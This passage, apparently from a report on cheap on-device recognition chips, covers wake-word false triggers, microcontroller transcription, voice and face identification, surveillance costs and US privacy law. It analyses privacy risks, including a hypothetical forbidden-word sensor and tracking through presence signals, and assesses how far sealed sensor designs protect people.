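Listening uses less energy than watching because there is less data to process. On de la Torre and colleagues' door device, a voice check took 0.017 joules and a person check took 0.068. The chip drew 50 to 60 milliwatts in both cases but finished the voice check in 0.3 seconds instead of 1.3. At one voice check a second, it would average 17 milliwatts, and the 11.1 watt-hour battery from the earlier example would last 27 days, though this optimistically assumes that the chip and microphone use no power between checks. Continuous person checks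 would empty the battery in nine days. A camera can also save power by taking one picture a minute, but a microphone that switches off for a minute misses anything people say during that time.

### How often keyword spotters trigger by mistake

Accuracy on one-second clips is a poor guide to how a device will perform when it listens all day. A device that checks a clip twice a second and wrongly accepts 1% of them will produce 1,728 false triggers a day. Developers therefore also test on continuous sound and count false triggers per hour.

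Espressif's *Benchmark*, a page of the chipmaker's own results, reports that the company's "Alexa" detector caught 98% of wake words in a quiet room, at both one and three metres. With background speech 4 decibels quieter than the speaker, it caught 94%. It triggered falsely once in 12 hours, but the page doesn't describe the sounds in the room during that time.

*Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) describes a harder test, which used recordings of speech without the wake phrase "Hey Snips", played back to back with no pauses. The detector triggered falsely 0.47 times an hour and missed 4.5% of genuine phrases. A compressed version triggered falsely 0.26 times an hour and missed 6.7%. Both versions have over 12 million parameters, making them far larger than Espressif's, and the researchers timed them on a server processor.

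The MLCommons consortium's MLPerf Tiny tests now include a 20-minute recording in which the word "Marvin" occurs 50 times among music, speech and traffic. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, a chip passes with up to eight false triggers and eight misses. This is a minimum standard for comparing hardware. A product that only just met it could trigger falsely every two and a half minutes on average, which is too often for home use.

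| Detector | Genuine words missed | False triggers, scaled to 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| "Alexa" (Espressif) | 2–6% | 2 |
| "Hey Snips", compressed (Kim and colleagues) | 6.7% | 6 |
| "Hey Snips", original (Kim and colleagues) | 4.5% | 11 |
| "Marvin", pass mark (MLCommons) | up to 16% | up to 576 |

*Launching Moonshine Micro* (Warden, 2026) announced free software that recognises 50 words using 520 KB of memory on an 80-cent chip. Developers can replace these words with their own. A custom word may work less well than "Alexa", which companies have spent years working on. The wearable's wake-word detector, which used only 15.4 KB of working memory, classified 73.9% of its validation clips correctly.

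### Transcription on a $5 chip

In *Introducing Moonshine the new state of the art for speech to text* (2024), Warden named memory as the main obstacle to transcription on microcontrollers. Even the smallest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech model, needed at least 30 MB. Two projects had overcome that obstacle by October 2026.

Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez (2026), in *Oído*, transcribe unrestricted English on an ESP32-S3 module that costs $5.19 and has no neural accelerator. Their first version took almost two seconds to process each second of speech, largely because of the time spent fetching weights. A live transcriber has to read the whole model again for each chunk of sound. About 5 MB of the 14 MB model fitted in the module's extra memory, which delivers 89 MB a second, and the rest sat in permanent storage, which delivers 32:

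5 ÷ 89 + 9 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.34 seconds

Reading alone took half the available time with 0.64-second chunks. The second version stores most weights in 4 bits, processes half as many frames and fetches the next weights while it multiplies the current ones. Its more accurate variant takes 0.72 seconds to process each second of speech.

Researchers measure transcription by the *word error rate*:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

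where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and *N* is the number of words actually spoken. On audiobook recordings, that variant has an error rate of 7.1% for clear speech and 16.4% for a harder set. Boumedine (2026), in *Streaming Speech Recognition on a Microcontroller*, achieved 4.3% and 10.3% with a model five times as large on the more powerful ESP32-P4, also faster than real time.

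Conversation across a room is harder to transcribe than an audiobook. When Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez tested their slower first version on recordings of meetings, it got about one word in five wrong, even though the speakers wore headsets. With four other people talking in the background, it got about one in four wrong. In a simulation of a speaker two metres away in a noisy, echoing kitchen, it got 11% wrong. They didn't repeat these tests with the faster version, which makes more errors than the slower one on clear speech.

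Even a flawed transcript can reveal what a conversation was about, and it takes up far less space than a recording. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech is about 54 KB of text, compared with 115 MB of uncompressed audio. Four megabytes would hold the text of more than three days of nonstop talk. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise that a device stores no audio, even if it keeps a transcript of nearly everything people say.

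The 80-cent chip can't do this yet, and Warden says full speech on such hardware still has to be developed. *Moonshine tiny* is a transcription model for larger devices, and its developers doubt that the cost of transcription is what limits surveillance projects. Their model card for *moonshine streaming tiny* lists non-consensual surveillance and speaker identification as uses they don't intend.

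### Telling voices apart

Speaker recognition works much like face recognition. A model turns a voice into numbers, which can then be compared. De la Torre and colleagues instead trained a classifier, as they did for faces, on 100 recordings of one person saying two set phrases. It accepted 6.25% of strangers and rejected the right speaker 8.7% of the time. A recording of the owner's voice could also fool the device.

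A device that covertly recognises people by voice can't ask them to repeat a phrase, so its model has to work on any speech. Balian, Tavarone and colleagues built such a model with 237,500 parameters (*Small footprint Text-Independent Speaker Verification for Embedded Systems*, 2020). Its *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, was 3.31% on a standard collection of celebrity recordings. They ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer much more powerful than a microcontroller, but at 8 bits per parameter the weights would take up only about 238 KB.

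Short snippets from real calls give far worse results. *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents* (2026) compares several larger models on live traffic, and the best had an equal error rate of 30.57%. One well-known model did little better than chance. Removing background noise first worsened the results of all the leading models. At an error rate of 30.57%, a stranger compared with ten enrolled voices would have a 97% chance of matching at least one, if the comparisons were independent. At 3.31%, the chance would be 29%. Small devices are therefore poorly suited to identifying whoever speaks nearby, unless they collect longer stretches of clean speech.

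### Gunshots, screams and breaking glass

MLCommons notes that the method behind its "Marvin" test also works for detecting gunshots and crying babies. Only the training sounds change, while the spectrogram and the network stay much the same. But loud, sudden noises often sound alike, and those that warrant an alarm are rare.

*Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) describes a phone app that messages friends when it detects sounds of distress. In tests with mild background noise, one setting caught 95% of these sounds with a false alarm rate of 1%. When volunteers carried the app around, it still sent about one false message every three hours, even after a second step merged alarms that came close together. In one count, that step cut 1,194 alarms to 11. A single volunteer caused a large share of the alarms.

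ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector that many US police forces have used, shows how hard it is to measure errors in the field. It is a much larger system than a single chip. Software locates a bang by comparing when the sound reaches microphones on roofs and poles, and staff review the sound before alerting the police. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), a report by the city's Office of Inspector General, examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police records showed evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%.

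The company replied that the report didn't cast doubt on its accuracy, which it put at 97% based on customer feedback. It also argued, fairly, that a shot may leave no physical evidence, since a gunman can drive off and a shell casing can stay inside a revolver. But the 97% has a similar weakness. It relies on police to report mistakes, and officers who find an empty street can't tell whether the noise was a gun or a firework. The 9.1% measures how often an alert led police to evidence. Neither figure measures how often the microphones were right, because that would take an independent record of which bangs were shots.

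### A sensor for forbidden words

Warden and colleagues argue for sensors that never release raw audio, but they also describe how someone could abuse one. A small device could alert a repressive government whenever somebody nearby says "democracy", "abortion" or "human rights". The 80-cent chip, which can recognise custom words, makes the detection part feasible.

Suppose a government installs 10,000 such devices and each triggers falsely once a day, half as often as Espressif's "Alexa" detector. People really say "democracy" near 100 of them, once each, and the devices catch 90% of those remarks. The share of alerts that are real is

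(100 × 0.9) / (10,000 × 1 + 100 × 0.9) = 90 / 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

Police who followed up ten alerts a day, chosen at random, would reach a real one about every 11 days.

The real rate of false triggers is probably higher than one a day. Warden and colleagues explain that companies choose wake words that sound unlike everyday speech, because similar words and fragments set off a detector. A censor listening for "democracy" can't choose a different word, and "democratic" and "democrat" share most of its sounds. Some of the 90 correct detections will also come from newsreaders on television.

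The system is useless for finding one person who made one remark, but it works better for finding meetings. If false triggers occur independently at an average of one a day, only about 37 of the 10,000 devices will have five or more on a given day. A device in a room where people say the word ten times will almost always reach five. With 20 such meetings, police would have about 57 places to check, including the 20 real meetings. False triggers tend to cluster, as they did with the distress app, so the actual list would be longer, but still far more useful than 10,090 separate alerts.

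The system can also intimidate people without finding anyone. Residents don't know the error rate, and a few police visits may be enough to convince them that they are being listened to. A government that wants to silence people or find an excuse to search their homes loses little when an alert is false. Deleting the audio also leaves the accused without a recording that could show the device misheard.

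### Whether spotting a word counts as eavesdropping

The US Wiretap Act generally bans intercepting a private conversation unless one of the speakers consents. It defines interception as the "aural or other acquisition" of a communication's contents with a device, and contents as any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". Neither definition requires a recording. The law covered only "aural" acquisition, which suggested that somebody had to be able to hear the words, until Congress added "or other" in 1986.

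In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a device logging the numbers dialled on a phone line didn't intercept calls, because it acquired none of their contents. By the same reasoning, a sensor that outputs "gunshot, 2:14" doesn't seem to intercept conversations. A sensor that outputs "democracy, 2:14" fits the definition of interception much better, because it reveals a word that somebody said and probably the subject of the conversation.

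An operator could argue that software discards almost all the speech and no human hears any of it. A similar argument didn't end a 2013 case in which Gmail users complained that Google's software scanned their emails to target advertisements. A federal judge in California let most of their claims proceed. She didn't decide whether Google had broken the law, and the case concerned emails, whereas the Act protects speech in a room only if the speaker can reasonably expect privacy. Still, the case makes it risky to assume that processing by a machine can't count as interception.

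State laws can be stricter. Illinois bans secretly using a device for "overhearing, transmitting, or recording all or any part" of a private conversation without everyone's consent. A device that keeps no audio isn't recording, but sending out a word it detects may count as transmitting part of the conversation. A court would also have to decide whether a chip can "overhear".

False triggers can also start a recording. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $95 million to settle claims that its voice assistant, Siri, had recorded private conversations after activating by mistake. The settlement became public in January 2025.

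Another Siri case concerns voices rather than words. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to give notice and get written consent before collecting a "voiceprint". In *Zaluda v. Apple*, users allege that Siri turns everything they say to it into lists of numbers that could identify the speaker. On 29 January 2026, Judge Michael Mullen allowed the case to proceed as a class action for Illinois residents who had used Siri since September 2014. *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class Comprised Of Customers* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick) reports an estimate of 2.6 to 3.9 million users. The Act sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation, so one violation per user would cost Apple at least $2.6 billion.

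Apple argued that users' situations differed too much for a single case, since Siri is optional, people activate it in different ways and its software has changed. The judge answered that people who never enabled Siri aren't in the class, and that the alleged process is the same for every user, however they activate Siri. He didn't rule on whether the numbers are voiceprints or whether Apple is liable.

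If the users win on the ground that the numbers *could* identify them, makers of simpler devices may also be at legal risk. De la Torre and colleagues' speaker check and Bartoli and colleagues' keyword spotter start from the same kind of sound features, so a keyword spotter computes features that could help recognise a voice, even if nobody uses them that way. A manufacturer could reply that a second of speech identifies people poorly, and cite the 30.57% error rate on live calls. A court would then have to decide how accurately a set of numbers must identify a speaker to count as a voiceprint.

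## How low cost changes who can watch and who is watched

Somebody who wanted to know when a neighbour came and went used to have to sit at a window and look. Few people had the time, so the neighbour enjoyed some privacy that no law had granted. This is *practical obscurity*, the protection people have because finding or following them takes effort, even where nothing forbids it. Critics of cheap recognition devices fear that it is disappearing. Their argument runs as follows:

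1. Effort has long limited surveillance.
2. Recognition at the sensor removes much of the effort of watching, sending and storing.
3. The law hasn't put another limit in its place.
4. More kinds of watcher will therefore watch more people.

The evidence is good on what it once cost to follow people, and much weaker on whether falling prices have led to more surveillance.

### What it cost to follow a car

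*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates what US federal agents spend to track a suspect. An agent of average experience costs about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits and works 2,600 hours, or about $50 an hour. Following a car covertly takes about five agents in five cars, positioned so that one can follow whichever way the suspect turns. Each car adds about $5 an hour. Wiring a GPS tracker into the suspect's car takes two agents an hour, and removing it takes them another hour, for a total of $200 in labor. The tracking service costs $40 a month.

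| Method | Cost over 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| Two agents in one car, following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location bought from the carrier (2009 prices) | $30–2,800 | $0.04–4.17 |

The beeper was also electronic, but it cut the cost by less than two-thirds because two agents still had to drive behind the vehicle. The GPS tracker cut the cost almost 300-fold further because agents no longer had to follow. Labour still made up $200 of the $240. Bankston and Soltani left out the price of the equipment and the time agents spend reviewing the data, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

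The FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use in early 2012. Bankston and Soltani point out that following that many suspects with five agents each would take 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the bureau had. That calculation assumes each agent works around the clock. If agents work 50 hours a week, following one suspect continuously takes about 17 of them, or about 50,000 for all 3,000 suspects. The labor required therefore limited long-term covert tracking.

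### A sensor for two cents an hour

Suppose an observer earns $30 an hour for noting who comes through a door. Two years contain 17,520 hours, so watching around the clock would cost $525,600. A $30 device that lasts two years costs

$30 ÷ 17,520 hours ≈ 0.17 cents an hour

Somebody also has to mount the device, keep it powered and fix it when it fails. If that comes to $300 over the two years, the cost is

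($30 + $300) ÷ 17,520 hours ≈ 1.9 cents an hour

The observer would be cheaper only if these illustrative prices were wrong by a factor of about 1,600. Installation and upkeep, which are mostly labour, now make up 91% of the device's cost. Halving them would save 0.86 cents an hour, compared with 0.17 cents for a free chip. Doubling the battery life, which halves the number of visits, may therefore reduce the cost of surveillance more than taking $10 off the board.

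Cheap recognition helps someone looking for one person much more than someone looking for a thousand, because checking alerts can cost far more than the device. On the busy street in the earlier example, a face matcher with 1,000 people enrolled could raise 476 false alarms a day. At two minutes each, checking them takes almost 16 hours and costs nearly $20 for every hour the camera runs, two-thirds of the observer's wage. With one person enrolled, checking adds about 2 cents an hour.

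Cheaper hardware also helps individuals who do the watching themselves. A man who wants to know when his former partner leaves home can install the device and check the alerts on his phone. The hardware is nearly his whole cash cost, so a fall from $300 to $30 matters more to him than to a city, which also has to pay wages.

Much of the saving in labour would be the same if the model ran on a server. Running it at the sensor mainly reduces the cost of sending and storing data. Continuous video at a modest two megabits a second takes up 21.6 GB a day, while a log of 5,000 sightings at 16 bytes each takes up 80 KB. An operator who keeps only the log needs no broadband connection or storage subscription, but can't go back later to look for a red coat that the model didn't record.

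A fixed sensor covers only one place, so it takes many of them to follow a car that a single GPS tracker could follow anywhere. Suppose a town runs plate readers at 200 junctions for two years at $330 each, or $66,000 in total. By Bankston and Soltani's method, tracking one car by GPS for the same period costs $1,160: $200 for labour and 24 monthly fees of $40. GPS is cheaper for up to 56 cars, and plate readers are cheaper beyond that. If 50,000 cars use the town's roads, the readers cost $1.32 per car. Adding another car costs almost nothing, so an operator who has paid for the network has little financial reason to limit it to suspects.

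### How the Supreme Court treated cost and duration

In *US v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a man's car by GPS for 28 days. All nine US Supreme Court Justices agreed that the police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches by the government. Justice Scalia's majority opinion relied on the fact that officers had physically attached a device to the car.

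Justice Alito, writing for four Justices, relied on cost and duration instead. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Tracking a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case. He accepted short-term monitoring on public streets but thought four weeks was clearly too long, without saying exactly how long would be acceptable. Justice Sotomayor, who had joined the majority, agreed with him about long-term tracking. She added that cheap, secret monitoring is not limited by two ordinary checks on the police, limited resources and community hostility.

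Scalia found Alito's test unworkable. He noted that the Court's earlier cases suggested officers could lawfully watch a person in public for four weeks, no matter how large a team they needed. He also asked why four weeks was "surely" too long, and how a court should treat surveillance that lasted two days.

The Court answered part of that question in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 12,898 location points from a robbery suspect's phone records, covering 127 days. The Court held, five to four, that this was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant to get such records. Chief Justice Roberts stressed that police could look up a person's past movements and that carriers logged everyone's, so officers didn't have to decide in advance whom to follow. The ruling covered seven days of records or more and left open whether obtaining fewer days is also a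 search.

On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended the protection to two hours of Google location data. Police looking for a bank robber had used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on the phones near a given place at a given time. The government argued that such a short record reveals little. Justice Kagan replied that even a brief record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the police were choosing their two hours from a complete location log. She left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

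The claim that law hasn't replaced the lost limit is therefore too broad, at least for police access to phone location. Bankston and Soltani wanted to go further, and proposed that police be presumed to invade a reasonable expectation of privacy whenever a new technique cuts the cost of surveillance at least tenfold. The Court has treated low cost as a reason for protection, but its reasoning in these cases doesn't depend on a ratio. The proposed rule also compares each technique only with the previous generation, so three successive fivefold cost cuts would make surveillance 125 times cheaper without triggering it.

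The claim is stronger for cheap cameras. Roberts wrote that *Carpenter* did not call security cameras into question. He and Kagan also relied on the fact that people carry phones into homes and doctors' offices, while a camera on a lamp post records only the street. A court could still compare a town full of plate readers to the 28 days of tracking in *Jones*, which also took place in public. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it offers no protection against a landlord or a neighbour acting alone.

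*Privacy Nicks* (2024) explains how legal protection could shrink further even if the law doesn't change, because many privacy rules depend on what society considers normal. If the law doesn't address each small intrusion by a doorbell, a watch or a pair of glasses, people get used to being observed, and the threshold for a violation rises. Alito had noted in *Jones* that people may come to accept a loss of privacy as inevitable.

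Legislatures can set limits that don't depend on people's expectations of privacy. Illinois's biometric privacy law, at issue in the Siri case, sets such limits for companies. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes capping the number of searches and seizures police can make over a given period. A cap would make surveillance scarce again however cheap it became, but officials would have to decide what counts as one search when a single camera scans thousands of people.

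### Phones, ordinary cameras and shared databases

Sceptics can reply that practical obscurity was gone before these chips arrived, because phones already track their owners. More than 500 million people had turned on Google's Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. At the time of *Carpenter*, phone companies kept location records for up to five years and often sold aggregated versions, without names, to data brokers. The price of tracking had also fallen by 2009, when the carrier Sprint charged the police $30 a month to locate a phone, or about 4 cents an hour. They can add that a sensor at 1.9 cents an hour only halves that price, and that it can't follow a person from place to place as a phone does.

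This objection is strong when applied to the police. It is weaker for private watchers, who can't demand a carrier's records but can buy a $30 device. People who want to go somewhere unobserved can also leave their phones at home, but a camera can still recognize their faces. Cheap sensors probably add least to what the police can learn about a phone user, and most to what an acquaintance can learn about anyone.

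Ordinary cameras are already cheap and common. *Surveillance Deputies* (2023) describes how civilians who buy and install Ring doorbells are automatically enrolled in an app for sharing videos with others within five miles, and how police regularly seek the footage. New kinds of watcher therefore appeared without on-device recognition. But these owners lack the time to watch everything they record. Watching a day of footage at eight times normal speed takes three hours, or $90 at the observer's wage, so an owner is unlikely to do it unless something has happened. Recognition software can make a searchable record of the uneventful days too.

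Tracking people across a city requires connecting many devices to one system, however cheap each device is. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* describes real-time crime centres, where US police bring together cameras, plate readers and gunshot detectors in one hub. Flock Safety, a private company that supplies police forces, scans 20 billion vehicles a month into a searchable national database, according to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*, an article critical of the company. Storage is a minor obstacle. At 16 bytes a sighting, a month of those scans would take up 320 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk. Persuading thousands of camera owners to feed the same system and keep their cameras working is much harder.

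Following people from place to place depends largely on a shared database. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its servers to users' phones, and it told the Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. The phones still record where they have been, but there is no longer one place to search. Similarly, ten thousand unconnected sensors would leave people hard to follow until somebody combined their logs. But someone who wants to know when a particular woman passes a particular door doesn't need a shared database.

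### Whether lower prices have led to more surveillance

Stewart and colleagues say a key reason sensors are spreading is that they cost less to make. They cite a count of 14.3 billion connected smart devices in 2022 and a forecast of 29 billion by 2027. The count doesn't separate cameras from other devices. They also attribute the growth to subscription sales and better on-device models, and they don't test whether price caused it. The figures don't show how many more people were put under surveillance because chips became cheaper.

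Police tracking offers closer evidence, although neither example here involves a recognition chip. In a 2012 survey that Bankston and Soltani cite, 83% of more than 70 police agencies used GPS to track suspects. The FBI's 3,000 trackers also allowed far more tracking than its agents could have done on foot or by car, so some of it would almost certainly not have happened at the old price. Geofence warrants spread even faster. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. But the police were also just learning that the technique existed, and the cost that had fallen was that of searching a database Google had already built.

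Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, examined 321 documented privacy incidents involving AI products to see whether AI had created each risk, made it worse or left it much the same. They classed surveillance as a risk that AI makes worse, which fits the view that recognition extends an old practice. However, the mechanism they emphasise is companies' demand for training data, and a device that runs a finished model doesn't need to collect any. Their incidents also come from a database of reported cases, so they can't show how common surveillance is or how it changes with price.

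It is also unclear who the additional targets would be. When following a car for four weeks cost $184,800, the price gave the most protection to people nobody would spend that much to watch, such as a tenant, a shop assistant or a former girlfriend. On this reasoning, low prices should spread surveillance to such people. Stewart and colleagues instead expect surveillance to grow most in communities and workplaces that are already heavily watched, because operators are more likely to install the technology there. Both could happen at once if employers and police add sensors where they already have cameras and private buyers put them in new places.

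## What processing on the device protects, and what it leaves exposed

Many engineers who build cheap recognition devices think they improve privacy. An appliance with a camera or microphone usually needs the answer to a narrow question, such as whether somebody is in the room. Warden and colleagues argue that such answers are rarely sensitive, while the *raw data* (the captured images or audio) can serve many other purposes. The device can run a model to extract the answer and then discard the image. Stewart and colleagues, including Warden, make a similar case for small sensors that send out one answer instead of a stream of raw data. How much this protects people depends on who threatens them and on what the answers reveal once stored.

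### A camera sealed behind one pin

In most products with a camera and a model, one processor runs everything, an arrangement Warden and colleagues call "Sensor 1.0". Operating systems for small chips seldom isolate one program's memory from another's, so the rest of the software, including the code that connects the product to the internet, can usually read the picture. An inspector who wants to be sure that the product isn't spying has to check all of its software, and the next update can invalidate that check.

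Their alternative, "Sensor 2.0", seals the camera and a separate microcontroller in one module. The model runs inside the module, and the product's main processor cannot access the module's memory. A person detector would send its output through the single signal pin described earlier. A module with more detailed output, such as which of several spoken commands it detected, would send short messages over a simple wired link.

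Warden and colleagues suggest building the module around a chip without Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a cellular radio, so that an outsider can easily confirm that it can't go online. Nobody can update its software after installation, so its faults can't be fixed, but they put the privacy guarantee first. The second microcontroller raises the price, in a market where a few cents can determine which design is chosen, and at first it would use more energy. One general-purpose model may also fail when the module is mounted in an unusual position, such as on a ceiling, where the camera sees only the tops of heads.

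A single pin can still carry a whole image. A frame of 96 by 96 pixels at 8 bits each has 73,728 bits, which an ordinary serial link can send over one wire in under a second. If the rest of the product reads the pin only once a minute, the same frame takes 51 days. The protection therefore depends on how often the product reads the pin, or on trusting that the module's software sends only what its maker promises.

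Warden and colleagues also want to let suppliers or their customers load adapted models, so that a farm could have a module that detects rodents instead of people. They consider the risk manageable because only the model's weights would change, not the program. But the weights determine what a model recognises, so new ones could turn a pin that means "person" into a pin that means "person in a headscarf". Warden and colleagues prefer loading such models during manufacture, which would at least keep the buyer from changing them later.

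Another of their proposed modules reads the digits on equipment displays, and they suggest that it might later read any text on a screen. If somebody pointed that version at a phone, it could send out private messages without releasing a picture, so keeping images inside the module protects people only to the extent that its output is harmless.

### Threats that local processing removes

Suppose a supplier sells a million home cameras that each recognise five people. If recognition runs on the supplier's server, one break-in can expose five million face templates and any stored footage. If each camera keeps its own templates, a burglar who takes one camera gets five. Local storage makes mass theft much harder, at least when the attacker can't reach all the devices through a shared network flaw, but it doesn't make an individual device harder to break into.

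Keeping footage on the owner's device also prevents the supplier's own staff from seeing it. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) reports that users are suing Meta, alleging that its glasses captured intimate footage of them and that paid reviewers abroad saw it.

A company also can't hand over data it doesn't have, so Google can no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History. Police can still try to get the data from an owner's device, but they have to know whose device to look for.

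A company can also reuse footage on its servers years later for another purpose, such as training AI models. It can't do this with an image that the next frame has overwritten. In October 2026 two US senators began investigating an allegation of such reuse. According to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*, Meta's glasses allegedly capture sensitive images without consent, and the company allegedly trains AI models on them.

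The table compares a camera that streams to a server, a Sensor 2.0 person detector, and a phone that stores a gallery of faces, assuming all three work as their makers describe.

| Threat | Camera that streams to a server | Sealed module with a one-bit output | Phone with its own face gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at the supplier | Exposes many customers' footage | Exposes a presence log at most | Exposes only what the supplier copies or sends |
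| Supplier's staff | Can view footage | Can view a presence log at most | See nothing unless the app uploads it |
| Legal demand to the supplier | Can yield footage | Can yield a presence log at most | Yields little |
| Later reuse | Possible for all stored footage | Possible only for the log | Possible for any faces the phone saves |
| Operator who spies on others | Sees pictures, and the supplier may notice | Learns when somebody is present | Learns who is present, and the supplier may not notice |
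| Theft of the device | Yields any footage stored on it | Yields the model | Yields templates and saved faces, if the thief gets past the lock |
| Harmful software update | Possible | Impossible | Possible |

The presence log appears in four rows of the middle column because the ban on networking applies only to the module itself. Warden and colleagues define their sensor as one that reports to "a wider system". That system may be an internet-connected thermostat, which can upload every change on the pin.

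### What 180 bytes a day can show

Suppose a landlord installs a presence sensor in the living room of a one-bedroom flat to control the heating. Each minute, it reports 1 if somebody is in the room and 0 if not. A day's record is 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes, which is less than two of the 128-byte face templates in the earlier storage example. A year of data on 1,000 flats would take up about 66 MB.

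On a typical weekday the zeros run from 11:20 at night to 6:45 in the morning, and again from 8:10 in the morning to 6:05 in the evening. The first gap is probably sleep and the second work. One day's record isn't enough to tell a night in bed from a night out, but a month of similar days makes the routine fairly clear and the exceptions easy to spot. Ones at 3 a.m. all week suggest illness, worry or a new baby. A weekend of zeros suggests an empty flat, which would interest both a burglar and a landlord.

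Visitors are harder to detect, because the sensor outputs 1 whether the room holds one person or six. If the landlord knows the tenant is at work, a 1 at eleven in the morning means somebody else is in the flat. But if the room stays occupied until two every Saturday night, the tenant may have guests or may just stay up late.

The detector's mistakes offer little protection. If it is wrong in 14% of minutes, roughly the error rate of the person detectors on their test images, no single minute's result is reliable. But if the landlord's software takes the majority result over 15 minutes in which nothing changes, and the errors are independent, it is wrong only about once in 2,700 times. A portrait that the detector mistakes for a person could cause the same error all night, and taking the majority wouldn't remove it.

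Sending less data helps only a little. A module that sends one bit an hour, or 3 bytes a day, would hide a short trip to the kitchen but still show the tenant's working hours. Keeping no history protects the tenant far more. If the pin connects directly to a lamp or a heating valve, the device can respond to each person without keeping a record. If the same module is connected to a thermostat with a cloud account, it can produce a record of the tenant's daily routine.

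### Following people by joining the answers

Stewart and colleagues argue that some risks come from the spread of sensors and not from any one device. They mention a coffee maker with a small camera that checks which type of pod the user inserts. That camera alone would be little use for surveillance, but ordinary products together can show when people open the fridge, how long they shower and which way they go to work.

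Anonymous presence signals can be joined in the same way. Suppose an office has a person detector over each corridor light. Somebody triggers the one by the lift at 8:58:10, the next one 14 seconds later and the last one outside room 312. Software can connect these into one walk because people move at fairly predictable speeds. It goes wrong when somebody else passes the next sensor at about the time it expects the first person. If others pass at random at an average rate of λ, the chance of such a mix-up within a time window *w* is

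*P* = 1 − e<sup>−λ*w*</sup>

With 30 other people an hour and a 10-second window, the chance of a mix-up is about 8% at each sensor, so the software would follow somebody past ten sensors without ambiguity about 43% of the time. With 600 people an hour, the chance of a mix-up is 81% at the first sensor. Presence signals can therefore reveal routes in a quiet office, a block of flats or a street at night, but not in a busy station. The estimate assumes that people walk independently, and colleagues who leave a meeting together would cause more mix-ups.

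A single point on the route can identify the person who walked it, even if no camera in the corridor recognises faces. If the route includes room 312 and only one person works there, that person almost certainly walked it. If it began at a door with a card reader, the employer can look up whose card was used.

Warden and colleagues count the ability to combine modules as an advantage. In their example, they pair a voice sensor with one that detects when somebody looks at it, so that saying "off" affects only the light the speaker is facing. They expect inspectors to test each module before a designer combines them. Inspecting modules separately would miss the office problem, because each corridor sensor works as intended and the risk arises in the software that stores and compares their signals.

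### When the owner of the device is the threat

Local processing keeps information from the supplier, which sometimes makes the person being watched less safe. The supplier of a cloud camera has a customer account, times of use and often the footage itself. It can close the account after a complaint, and police can ask it for records. If the device works locally without an account, the supplier can't notice misuse or give police any records. Local processing therefore protects the privacy of a man who watches his former partner's door and deprives her of a possible source of evidence.

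The sealed design also limits him by giving him no picture or name. This protection comes from the restricted output, not from running the model locally. The Stanford wildlife board also runs its model on the chip, but its owner can look at every frame on its memory card. Even with restricted output, a yes-or-no answer may be all a stalker needs if only one person lives behind the door.

A device can also put its owner at risk. A cheap board usually keeps its program, its model and any enrolled faces in permanent storage. If the maker left that storage unencrypted, anyone who takes the board can copy its contents. Many chips can encrypt their storage and block the connections that engineers use for testing, but makers of cheap products don't always turn these protections on. Even when they are on, specialists can sometimes defeat them, for example by measuring tiny changes in power use while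 the chip works with its secret key.

Someone whose face template is stolen can't change their face the way they would change a password. A thief who has both the templates and the encoding model can run photographs through the model and see which ones match. If the device was at the door of a women's refuge, that could reveal who lives there. Researchers have also trained networks to turn templates back into recognisable faces. How well this works depends on the encoding model and on how much the attacker knows about it.

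Some devices have no separate gallery to steal because the information about a person's appearance is in the model's weights. De la Torre and colleagues, for example, trained their door device to recognise one authorised person. A thief who copied that model could use it to detect the person in other photographs. A module that only detects people in general contains no information about a particular person's appearance, so a thief learns no more from it than from a new one in a shop.

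### NameTag, a face gallery on the phone

Meta's NameTag ran much more of the recognition process on the user's devices than a cloud service would, but the company could still change what the phone was able to recognize. EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, dates the first news of the plan to 13 February, when the *New York Times* reported that Meta wanted to add face recognition to its glasses, possibly within the year. EPIC asked federal and state regulators to block it. In March, Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) published a letter in which three senators asked Meta to explain its plans. The senators accepted that the technology might help blind people.

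In early June the magazine *WIRED* reported that the code was already on users' phones, inside the Meta AI app that the glasses rely on. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026) relayed the report on 4 June and noted that the feature didn't appear to be switched on. According to Constantin's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026), the code had been there since January.

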